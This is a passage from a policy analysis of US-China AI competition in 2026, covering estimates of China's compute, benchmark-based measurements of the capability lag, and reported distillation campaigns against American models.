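The export method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the dealer method about 700,000. Epoch combined them into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The rough agreement between the two methods is mildly reassuring, but both depend on what prosecutors and journalists found, and they share some cases.

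Trade statistics offer a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show how much went through other countries.

Epoch's median is about 200,000 above ChinaTalk's because Epoch assumed somewhat more chips and that more of them were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each worth about 2.5 H100s. A single case can also move these estimates a lot. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the alleged Supermicro scheme broke.

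For the larger training run, the disagreement hardly matters. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch's raises China's total supply to about 3 million, which lowers the run's share from 52% to 47%. Even Epoch's upper limit lowers it only to 36%. It is also unclear how well smuggled chips work in large clusters, since Nvidia doesn't service them.

### Rented chips

Chinese developers can rent chips in foreign data centres without moving any hardware into China. Zakaria called this the "mother of all uncertainties". He asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would tell him.

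Analysts have also changed their minds about what these chips can be used for. In April, Zakaria thought that the delay in communicating with distant data centres would probably stop Chinese developers from using them for large training runs. A reader objected that the delay wouldn't matter much, and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were the more likely obstacle. The objection seems right, because although a training run needs very fast connections between its chips, the chips can all be in one building in Malaysia while the engineers work in Beijing.

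By November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* had estimated that rented chips made up a fifth of China's total supply but a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It cited an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could only have rented those chips or obtained smuggled ones.

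Rented chips are also the easiest for the US government to take away. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence if a foreign data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Existing providers have ninety days to get one or face future export restrictions.

If the 1.2 million rented chips are a third of what China can use for frontier training, the total is about 3.6 million. The larger run would take 40% of that, or 60% of what remained if China lost access to the rented chips. It probably won't lose them all, because Chinese companies might stretch the rule's exception for systems that recommend content, and ChinaTalk doubted that the Commerce Department would enforce the rule firmly. ChinaTalk estimated that each additional tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier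 compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

### Why the totals differ

The estimates of China's compute available in late 2026 seem to conflict. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reported an estimate by IFP that China had 4.6 million H100-equivalents and would have 8.8 million in 2027. ChinaTalk's figure was 2.8 million, probably lower than IFP's 4.6 million mainly because it relied largely on sales up to the end of 2025. IFP put rented compute at about 1 million, roughly a fifth of its total, and ChinaTalk's November model had a similar share. But if ChinaTalk's 1.2 million rented chips are a fifth of the supply, the total would be nearer 6 million, so even recent estimates are perhaps 30% apart.

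Old counts quickly become misleading. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, examined 500 systems and found that their performance had doubled every nine months. The leading system in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, and seventeen months later Colossus 2 had more than a million H100-equivalents. Counts that include only known facilities also tend to be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data on verified systems and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure was opaque.

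Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power are easier to compare once it is clear whether they include rented chips. Epoch used customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips have gone since 2022. In October 2026 it found that 72% of the computing power had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which includes rented chips, is 14% of the 20 million it took as the world total. Without rented chips, China's share falls to about 9%, close to Epoch's figure.

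The United States has about seven times as much compute as China according to Epoch's shares, whereas IFP gives it a sixteenfold advantage in compute for training. The estimates may differ because the two groups counted differently. They could also differ because leading Chinese developers can use a smaller part of their country's chips for training than their American competitors can.

### What Huawei can produce

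Huawei's output shows how far China could replace foreign chips if it lost access to them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also far weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast at arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch's range. The analysis that Anthropic cited in May also gave 4% for 2026.

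Epoch considers memory the main bottleneck. The most capable AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Huawei can get little of it from Chinese factories. Epoch thinks only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM, 750,000 will use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 or so will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

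Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch estimates that even an implausibly large smuggling operation, bringing in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to Huawei in 2028, would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

These percentages are more useful for judging whether China can keep up over several years than whether it can match a single run, which takes a fixed number of chips. At 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, Huawei would need about 20 months to make enough for the larger run, regardless of how many chips Nvidia sold in that time.

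Huawei's chips may also be less useful for training than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI says DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's because it couldn't complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. In July 2025, Epoch described the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years.

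Reports since then have been more favourable. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt data centre stocked entirely with Chinese chips and would train its models there, although this came from a single unnamed person. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, by techbuzzchina, examines whether that claim is technically plausible. If such claims are true, the software problem is shrinking, but outsiders still wouldn't know what share of peak speed the chips achieved, which the formula needs.

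Over the next few years, American policy on chip exports could affect China's computing power more than anything Huawei does. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Council was arguing against such sales, but the comparison is roughly consistent with Epoch's production figures.

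### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Nobody outside China has located most of the chips in China's national total, but analysts can check more at individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. That would give it 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how Epoch estimated which chips were at the site without being able to see them. Epoch counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat they could remove, and inferred the electrical power from that. The cooling could support 286 megawatts across four buildings, three of them in operation, which is fairly close to the 304 megawatts of the site's substation and the 230 megawatts of its backup generators.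 Epoch then used Huawei's sales and the usual delay before installation to estimate that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

The power estimate is therefore better supported than the chip count. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Epoch also lowered its figure for the site from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents on the day it published its report. It cut its projection for the completed site from 168,000 to 141,000.

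If Huawei's chips ran at 40% of their peak performance, the campus could finish the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about six months, but the run of 5 × 10²⁷ would take nearly five years. On this evidence, Huawei could match the smaller run at Horinger, but China would need much bigger clusters or a way to train across many sites to match the larger one.

Construction times also help in estimating how quickly a rival could respond. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was operating by June 2025. Epoch finds that buildings there take about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. Other Chinese builders are faster. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes a site elsewhere in Inner Mongolia where the energy company Envision built the first 120 megawatts in less than a year. So a rival that had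 to build from nothing after learning of the leader's run would probably need about a year before it could start training. A rival with an empty building and a delivery of chips could start much sooner. Satellites give a good deal of warning of new construction, unless the rival hides the site, but very little warning that chips are being installed in an existing building.

### Power is a poor substitute for counting chips

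Electricity is easier to observe than chips, and China can add it quickly, but a megawatt supports less computing there than in the United States. Huawei's Horinger campus uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2, an American campus, uses about 0.85. An analyst who assumed the two were equally efficient would overestimate Horinger's computing power by a factor of about 2.5.

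New sites also tend to get attention for the power they might eventually use. If Z.ai's whole gigawatt went to computing equipment as efficient as Horinger's, the site would need about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Z.ai will either wait years for its chips or leave other Chinese customers short. Power is a much better guide to computing capacity in the United States, where chips are easier to obtain and developers struggle to find enough electricity.

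Chinese computing is also expensive. Epoch estimates that Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about $32,000. At those prices, a site for the larger run would cost about $115 billion in China and $47 billion in the United States. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would struggle to pay for such a site without help from the state or from the large technology groups that own some of them.

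### What a national total hides

ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents would give the country nearly twice the chips that the larger run needs. But if ten companies each held a tenth of them, a company working alone would take about 17 months to finish the run, or almost three years if half its chips were busy serving users.

The second problem is common. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to use them to run its models for users and has no current plans to train there. These chips would add around 80,000 H100-equivalents to China's total without speeding up its next training run. DeepSeek could decide to train on them instead, but it would then have to find other chips for its customers or turn them away.

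Many other Chinese chips seem to do very little. Tencent estimated that graphics processors in Chinese computing centres were in use less than 30% of the time on average, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior* (2026). This is different from the 40% in the formula, which describes how fast a chip works during training. Since Chinese developers are short of computing power, the most likely explanation for the idle chips is that many are held by organisations with little use for them, or are too old or scattered for the companies that need them. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) criticised Chinese industrial policy for allocating chips to companies inefficiently.

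Beijing could make better use of some of the scattered chips. RAND describes a planned national network to pool computing from public and private data centres. This could help a good deal with serving users, since each request needs only a few chips and can go wherever there is room. Training is harder to spread across sites because the chips in a run constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them waiting, which lowers the share of peak speed they achieve. Mixing Nvidia and Huawei chips, which use different software, would make this worse. Beijing might gain more by moving users to the scattered chips and freeing the best clusters for training.

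Even within one site, the network can limit what the chips achieve. Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking more of them closely together. It plans a system of 8,192 chips for late 2026 and one of 15,488 for late 2027. Epoch regards such networking as the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia. But Huawei can't give every pair of chips in systems this large a full-speed connection, so performance depends on how well engineers arrange the work across the chips. Huawei also hasn't published the measurements outsiders need to judge that performance.

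Engineers are harder to count than chips, and the total number of AI researchers is a poor guide to how many can keep a run going across 100,000 processors. DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend chips shows that even one of China's best teams, with the manufacturer's help, could fail on unfamiliar hardware, though the experience may have made the next attempt easier. RAND thought state support was helping to supply talent and expected China to remain at least a close second to the United States, but it considered chips a bottleneck that money would not easily remove.

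## What do tests of a rival's released models show about how far behind it is?

Counting chips helps to estimate what a rival could train, but outsiders can directly test the models it has already released. Testers usually run the rival's model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and look for an older model from the leading country that does about equally well. If that model came out eight months earlier, the rival is about eight months behind.

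The US Commerce Department used roughly this method to get its figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests both American and Chinese models, ran DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026).

### From test results to months

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed item response theory from research on exams. It treated the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has one ability and each task has one difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale,

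$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})/400}}$$

On CAISI's scale, a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each field equal weight. This method can place old and new models on one scale even if they were tested on partly different benchmarks.

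OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek V4's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds are 4. DeepSeek V4's odds are then about 4/14, so it solves the task about 22% of the time.

A fourteenfold difference in the odds of success produces different gaps in success rates on easier and harder tasks. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99% of the time, DeepSeek V4 should solve it about 88% of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves it half the time, DeepSeek V4 should solve it only about 7% of the time. A benchmark with equal numbers of these easier and harder tasks would give average scores of about 75% and 47%, which makes the difference look much smaller than fourteenfold.

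CAISI then plotted the scores against the models' release dates and drew one line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The Chinese line ran about eight months behind. Comparing individual models gives the same gap, since DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

These figures imply that the American frontier rose by about 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 points a month. CAISI gave each of the two scores a 28-point margin of error. If the errors are independent, the gap is uncertain by about 40 points, or three weeks of American progress. The choice of tests can easily change the estimated gap by more than that.

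A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If American scores had risen half as fast, the same 460-point gap would have meant a lag of about 17 months. So if the leader speeds up, the lag can shrink even while the gap in ability grows.

### DeepSeek's results and CAISI's

According to DeepSeek's own data, V4 was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had been out for about two months. CAISI placed it six months further behind. The difference comes mostly from benchmarks that DeepSeek's report didn't include. Misreporting probably doesn't explain the gap, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

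| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (reasoning) | Held out | 79% | 63% | 46% |
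| PortBench (software) | Held out | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek V4 matches Opus 4.6 on the public science and mathematics tests but trails it by 16 or 17 points on the two held-out benchmarks. Developers can't train on the held-out questions because they are unpublished, although a few outside parties may have seen those in ARC-AGI-2. The contrast is clearest on the two software tests, where DeepSeek V4 trails by 5 points on the public one and by 16 on PortBench, a held-out test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language.

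Part of the explanation may be that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes mild tuning of this sort as standard across the industry, and reports that many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. Tuning can't explain everything, because DeepSeek V4 did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public too. The model may be worse at long tasks that involve using a computer. The mathematics tests are also too easy to separate the best models, which nearly all score above 90%.

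The same pattern appeared before DeepSeek V4, when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in late 2025. Kimi scored 93% on the mathematics benchmark SMT 2025, slightly above GPT-5's 92%, but only 40% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 74%. A developer that reported only its mathematics results could have claimed to be level with American developers.

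Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, placing its coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 solved 42% of PortBench, while Opus 4.8 solved 61% and even the older Opus 4.6 did significantly better than GLM-5.2. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity it was similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months.

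Much of China's apparent two-month gain on the United States since DeepSeek V4 may come from changes in CAISI's tests. The July assessment has no abstract reasoning benchmark, the field in which DeepSeek V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and it adds a benchmark on exploiting software flaws. On seven of the eight benchmarks used for both models, the scores of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 differ by only about two percentage points. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on CTF-Archive-Diamond, with 39% against 32%.

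### Why other lags are shorter or longer

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested only cybersecurity and compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters stay with the developer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Comparing open-weight with closed models is in practice close to comparing China with the United States, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

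The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. UK AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 was five months behind on the short tasks, and on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

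The lag seems longer for long tasks, as CAISI's results also suggest. UK AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it calculated how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day. This lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The data end around December 2025, so these figures mostly measure past gaps.

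Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones from January to May 2026, but it used a generous rule for deciding when an open model had caught up. Epoch repeatedly recalculated its index of model performance from random samples of its benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

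Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. That probably explains some of the difference between Epoch's estimate and CAISI's estimate of eight months.

A model's estimated lag can depend heavily on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was about one and a half months behind the US frontier on the firm Artificial Analysis's index, and about five months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short coding problems and tests of AI agents, the kinds of tasks on which developers work hardest to improve performance. Such an index is more useful for choosing a product than for judging whether a rival could match a general advance.

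### What a gap of 2.7% means

Some widely quoted figures make the gap look tiny. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. The figure comes from Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The two models' scores differed by 39 points, which is 2.7% of about 1,450.

The percentage has no real meaning, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, users would still prefer the same answers as often as before, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. The difference in points does mean something. Arena's scale works like CAISI's, with an opposing model in place of the task, so

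$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56$$

Users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This small advantage reflects only which answer people like better. On everyday requests, both models may do well enough that users can hardly tell them apart, even if only one could attack a company network. Stanford's arithmetic would turn CAISI's 460-point gap into about 58%, which is no more meaningful than 2.7%.

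The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence in October 2026. A newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 3%. LiveBench does have a meaningful zero, but both models score high on it, so the same gap is a larger percentage of the points they lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more.

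By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one scored 65, a gap of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Less than two months earlier, the gap was 3% on a different test. The increase overstates how far Chinese developers fell behind in that time. It came partly from stronger models that American companies released in between, and partly from the difference in tests, since Artificial Analysis had recently added some on which Chinese models did worse.

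### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI is part of the department that runs American chip controls, so it may have reasons to prefer a particular answer. In 2025 it headlined its evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models with their shortcomings and risks, and reported that they were behind American models on performance, cost, security and adoption. Its 2026 evaluation was less one-sided. In it, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

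CAISI's main answer to suspicions of bias is that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. This rules out picking the tests on which DeepSeek V4 did worst. It doesn't show that the benchmarks were the right ones, or that abstract reasoning should count as much as software engineering. Outsiders also can't check the PortBench results, because CAISI keeps the questions private, as a held-out test requires. CAISI has promised to publish a fuller description.

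Testers can also make a model look weak by running it badly. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, for example, were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced the GPQA result partly to rule out mistakes. On long tasks, CAISI gave all models the same basic software for using tools and the same limit on how much text each could process. This treated the models equally, but it doesn't show what each could do with software built for it. UK AISI thinks its own setup slightly underrates open-weight models.

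Tests that give each model the same text limit also do not account for differences in price. UK AISI estimated that an attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4, so a user could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help a lot if DeepSeek V4 failed by bad luck, but very little if it always got stuck at the same step.

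A more technical objection, raised in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), is that AI benchmark results often differ from the kind of data the statistical method was designed for. Exam researchers usually have far more students than CAISI's 35 models, many of which are closely related. CAISI's version also assumes that each model has a single ability, although DeepSeek V4 nearly equals GPT-5.5 in science and is far behind in hacking. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report from CAISI's parent agency, found that explicit statistical models make benchmarking more reliable. The approach is reasonable for an overall ranking, but a leader worried about one ability should look at the results for that ability.

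### From lag to response time

Even perfectly measured, lag would tend to be shorter than the response time. Suppose the leader releases a better model every six months and the rival matches each one after nine. On the day the rival matches a model, the leader's next one has been out for three months, so the lag is three months. It then grows to nine months before the rival matches that model too. The average lag is six months, although the rival needs nine to match any given model.

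Epoch's data seem to fit this. When Epoch measured its seven-month average, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In Epoch's later data, Kimi K2.5 is slightly ahead of o3, a lag of about nine months. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April 2026, about eight months after GPT-5's release. The scores are close enough that these dates could easily be off by a few months.

The maximum lag of 14 months may be the most relevant number for a leader considering a big advance. It dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. GPT-4 was a large step forward, and matching it took twice the average lag, but Chinese developers were much less experienced then. UK AISI also cautions that its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent advances in hacking made by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's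 Mythos Preview.

scaling01 tried to forecast the time to match Mythos Preview. Its estimated score on Epoch's index is 161, and the best Chinese model in July 2026 had about 155.5. Moonshot's scores were rising by about 14 points a year, so it would need almost five more months, on top of the three that had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. That makes about eight months in total. Fitting trend lines gave just under nine months for Moonshot and eleven for Chinese developers as a whole, both well above the current lag of about five. The forecast assumes that progress stays on trend, and the score for Mythos Preview is itself an estimate.

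Tests of released models also miss whatever developers are using in-house. The lag between the best models that exist is

$$\text{true lag} = \text{measured lag} + \text{leader's delay before release} - \text{rival's delay before release}$$

A measured lag of eight months means a true lag of ten if American developers wait three months before releasing a model and Chinese developers wait one. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before the company announced it. Outsiders know much less about Chinese delays, and a developer could also hide a model.

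Lags also reflect the chips a rival had in the past. A model released in November may have trained on chips its developer rented in the spring, so a loss of chips can take months to show up in tests. Chinese developers may now be in that position. Tom's Hardware, a trade publication, cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and forecast that the gap could grow to nine months. The latest measurement it cited, from Epoch, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tests would be just as slow to show a gain from new chips.

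A test requires only enough chips to run a few copies of a model. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia chips in the cloud, so its results show what the model can do but not how many copies DeepSeek could run in China. If two countries have equally good models, but one can run a million copies and the other only 100,000, the first can get roughly ten times as much research done, provided that the work divides easily. A cyberattack may need only a few copies. A rival that has matched the leader's test scores may therefore already be able to respond to some uses of the model but still be years away from matching others.

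## Could a rival match the move by copying it?

A rival with too few chips for a large training run may still be able to match the result by copying. It can train its own model on answers from the leader's model, steal the trained model or the research behind it, or build on methods and models that others have published.

The best-documented method is distillation, in which the rival trains its own model on a large number of responses from the leader's model. The leader's chips compute every response, so they supply part of the computation the rival needs.

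How much the rival saves depends on which stage of training the responses replace. Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power. Post-training then improves how it performs particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), associates distillation mainly with post-training. If post-training took a share *p* of the leader's compute and distillation replaces a fraction *r* of it, then

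$$\text{rival's compute} = \text{leader's compute} \times (1 - p\,r)$$

The rival in the first section's example needed 600 days to repeat the leader's run. If post-training took a fifth of that run and distillation replaces 90% of the post-training, the rival still needs about 490 days. If post-training took half the run, the rival needs 330 days, or 300 if distillation replaces all of the post-training.

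But a rival that already has a strong pretrained model when the leader releases a new one can start copying at once and respond much sooner. A judgement about distillation therefore also depends on how good the rival's own pretrained models are.

The leader can sometimes detect distillation in its own records, for example when hundreds of accounts send very similar requests. Outsiders can look for a model that calls itself by another developer's name or imitates the style of that developer's models. This evidence is weaker, because the internet contains plenty of text written by American models, and a new model trained on that text can pick up their habits by accident.

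### The accusations of 2026

The most detailed public accusations come from Anthropic, which doesn't offer its Claude models in China. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax allegedly collected over 13 million of those exchanges and DeepSeek about 150,000. Anthropic said it had identified the companies partly from network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

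OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a House committee. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises the memorandum's main claim, that foreign entities based mostly in China were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. Kratsios cited information the government held. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he also conceded that the copiers could not reproduce the originals' full capabilities.

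In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
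| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Even the company under attack may find such campaigns hard to measure. Lawfare described a letter in which Anthropic told American lawmakers it had counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. If both counts are right, at least 122 million more followed in the next eight weeks, or over two million a day. Either Alibaba sped up a great deal or Anthropic at first missed much of Alibaba's activity.

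Three American security agencies added their own accusations the same month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers and claims that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, which is puzzling because DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant a later version of V3.

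### What the accused companies answered

DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI when *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) covered the February accusations, and Alibaba didn't respond to the *Global Times* in June. Moonshot denied that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture.

The fullest reply came from China's Ministry of Commerce. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials seem to have been slightly more flexible in private. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports that in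 July they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The leader's estimate of a rival's response time depends on whether the copying happened and how much it helped, not on whether distillation is fair. The charge of a double standard does have some force, though. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people accuse the American developers of training on others' data without permission.

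There is fairly good evidence that the distillation happened. Several American companies reported similar campaigns, and the ministry described distillation as common practice, which gives little reason to think Chinese developers avoid it. But outsiders can't check the attributions, because the companies and agencies hold the underlying records.

The exchange counts are also a poor measure of how much copied material went into training. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, saving at least some for training. It says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research software. Both uses would add to the count, but they are distillation only if the company trains on the results.

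### How much does distillation contribute?

The three security agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are weak evidence for it. A company that collects 100 million exchanges clearly wants them, but it might get most of the benefit from the first million, or find that its own methods matter more than the exchanges.

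Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that distillation gives Chinese companies a significant part of the training process at almost no cost, but not all of it. They still need computing power to complete the rest of the training and to serve the finished model to customers. He doubts that the United States can fully stop distillation, so he would cut Chinese developers off from American computing power instead.

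McGuire and the agencies may both be right. Copying could account for most of a Chinese model's skill at programming while saving only a fifth of the chips needed to train it. McGuire's view also fits Kratsios's concession in NSTM-4. But McGuire wants tighter chip controls, and his argument supports them.

One could measure the gain directly by training two copies of the same pretrained model, one on a stronger model's responses and the other on data its developer made without them, and comparing the results. Anthropic says its own research on distillation found "significant uplift" in programming, tool use and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. It gives no figures, so a reader can't tell whether the uplift amounts to two weeks of progress or six months. IFP does give a figure, a rough estimate of 6.5 months.

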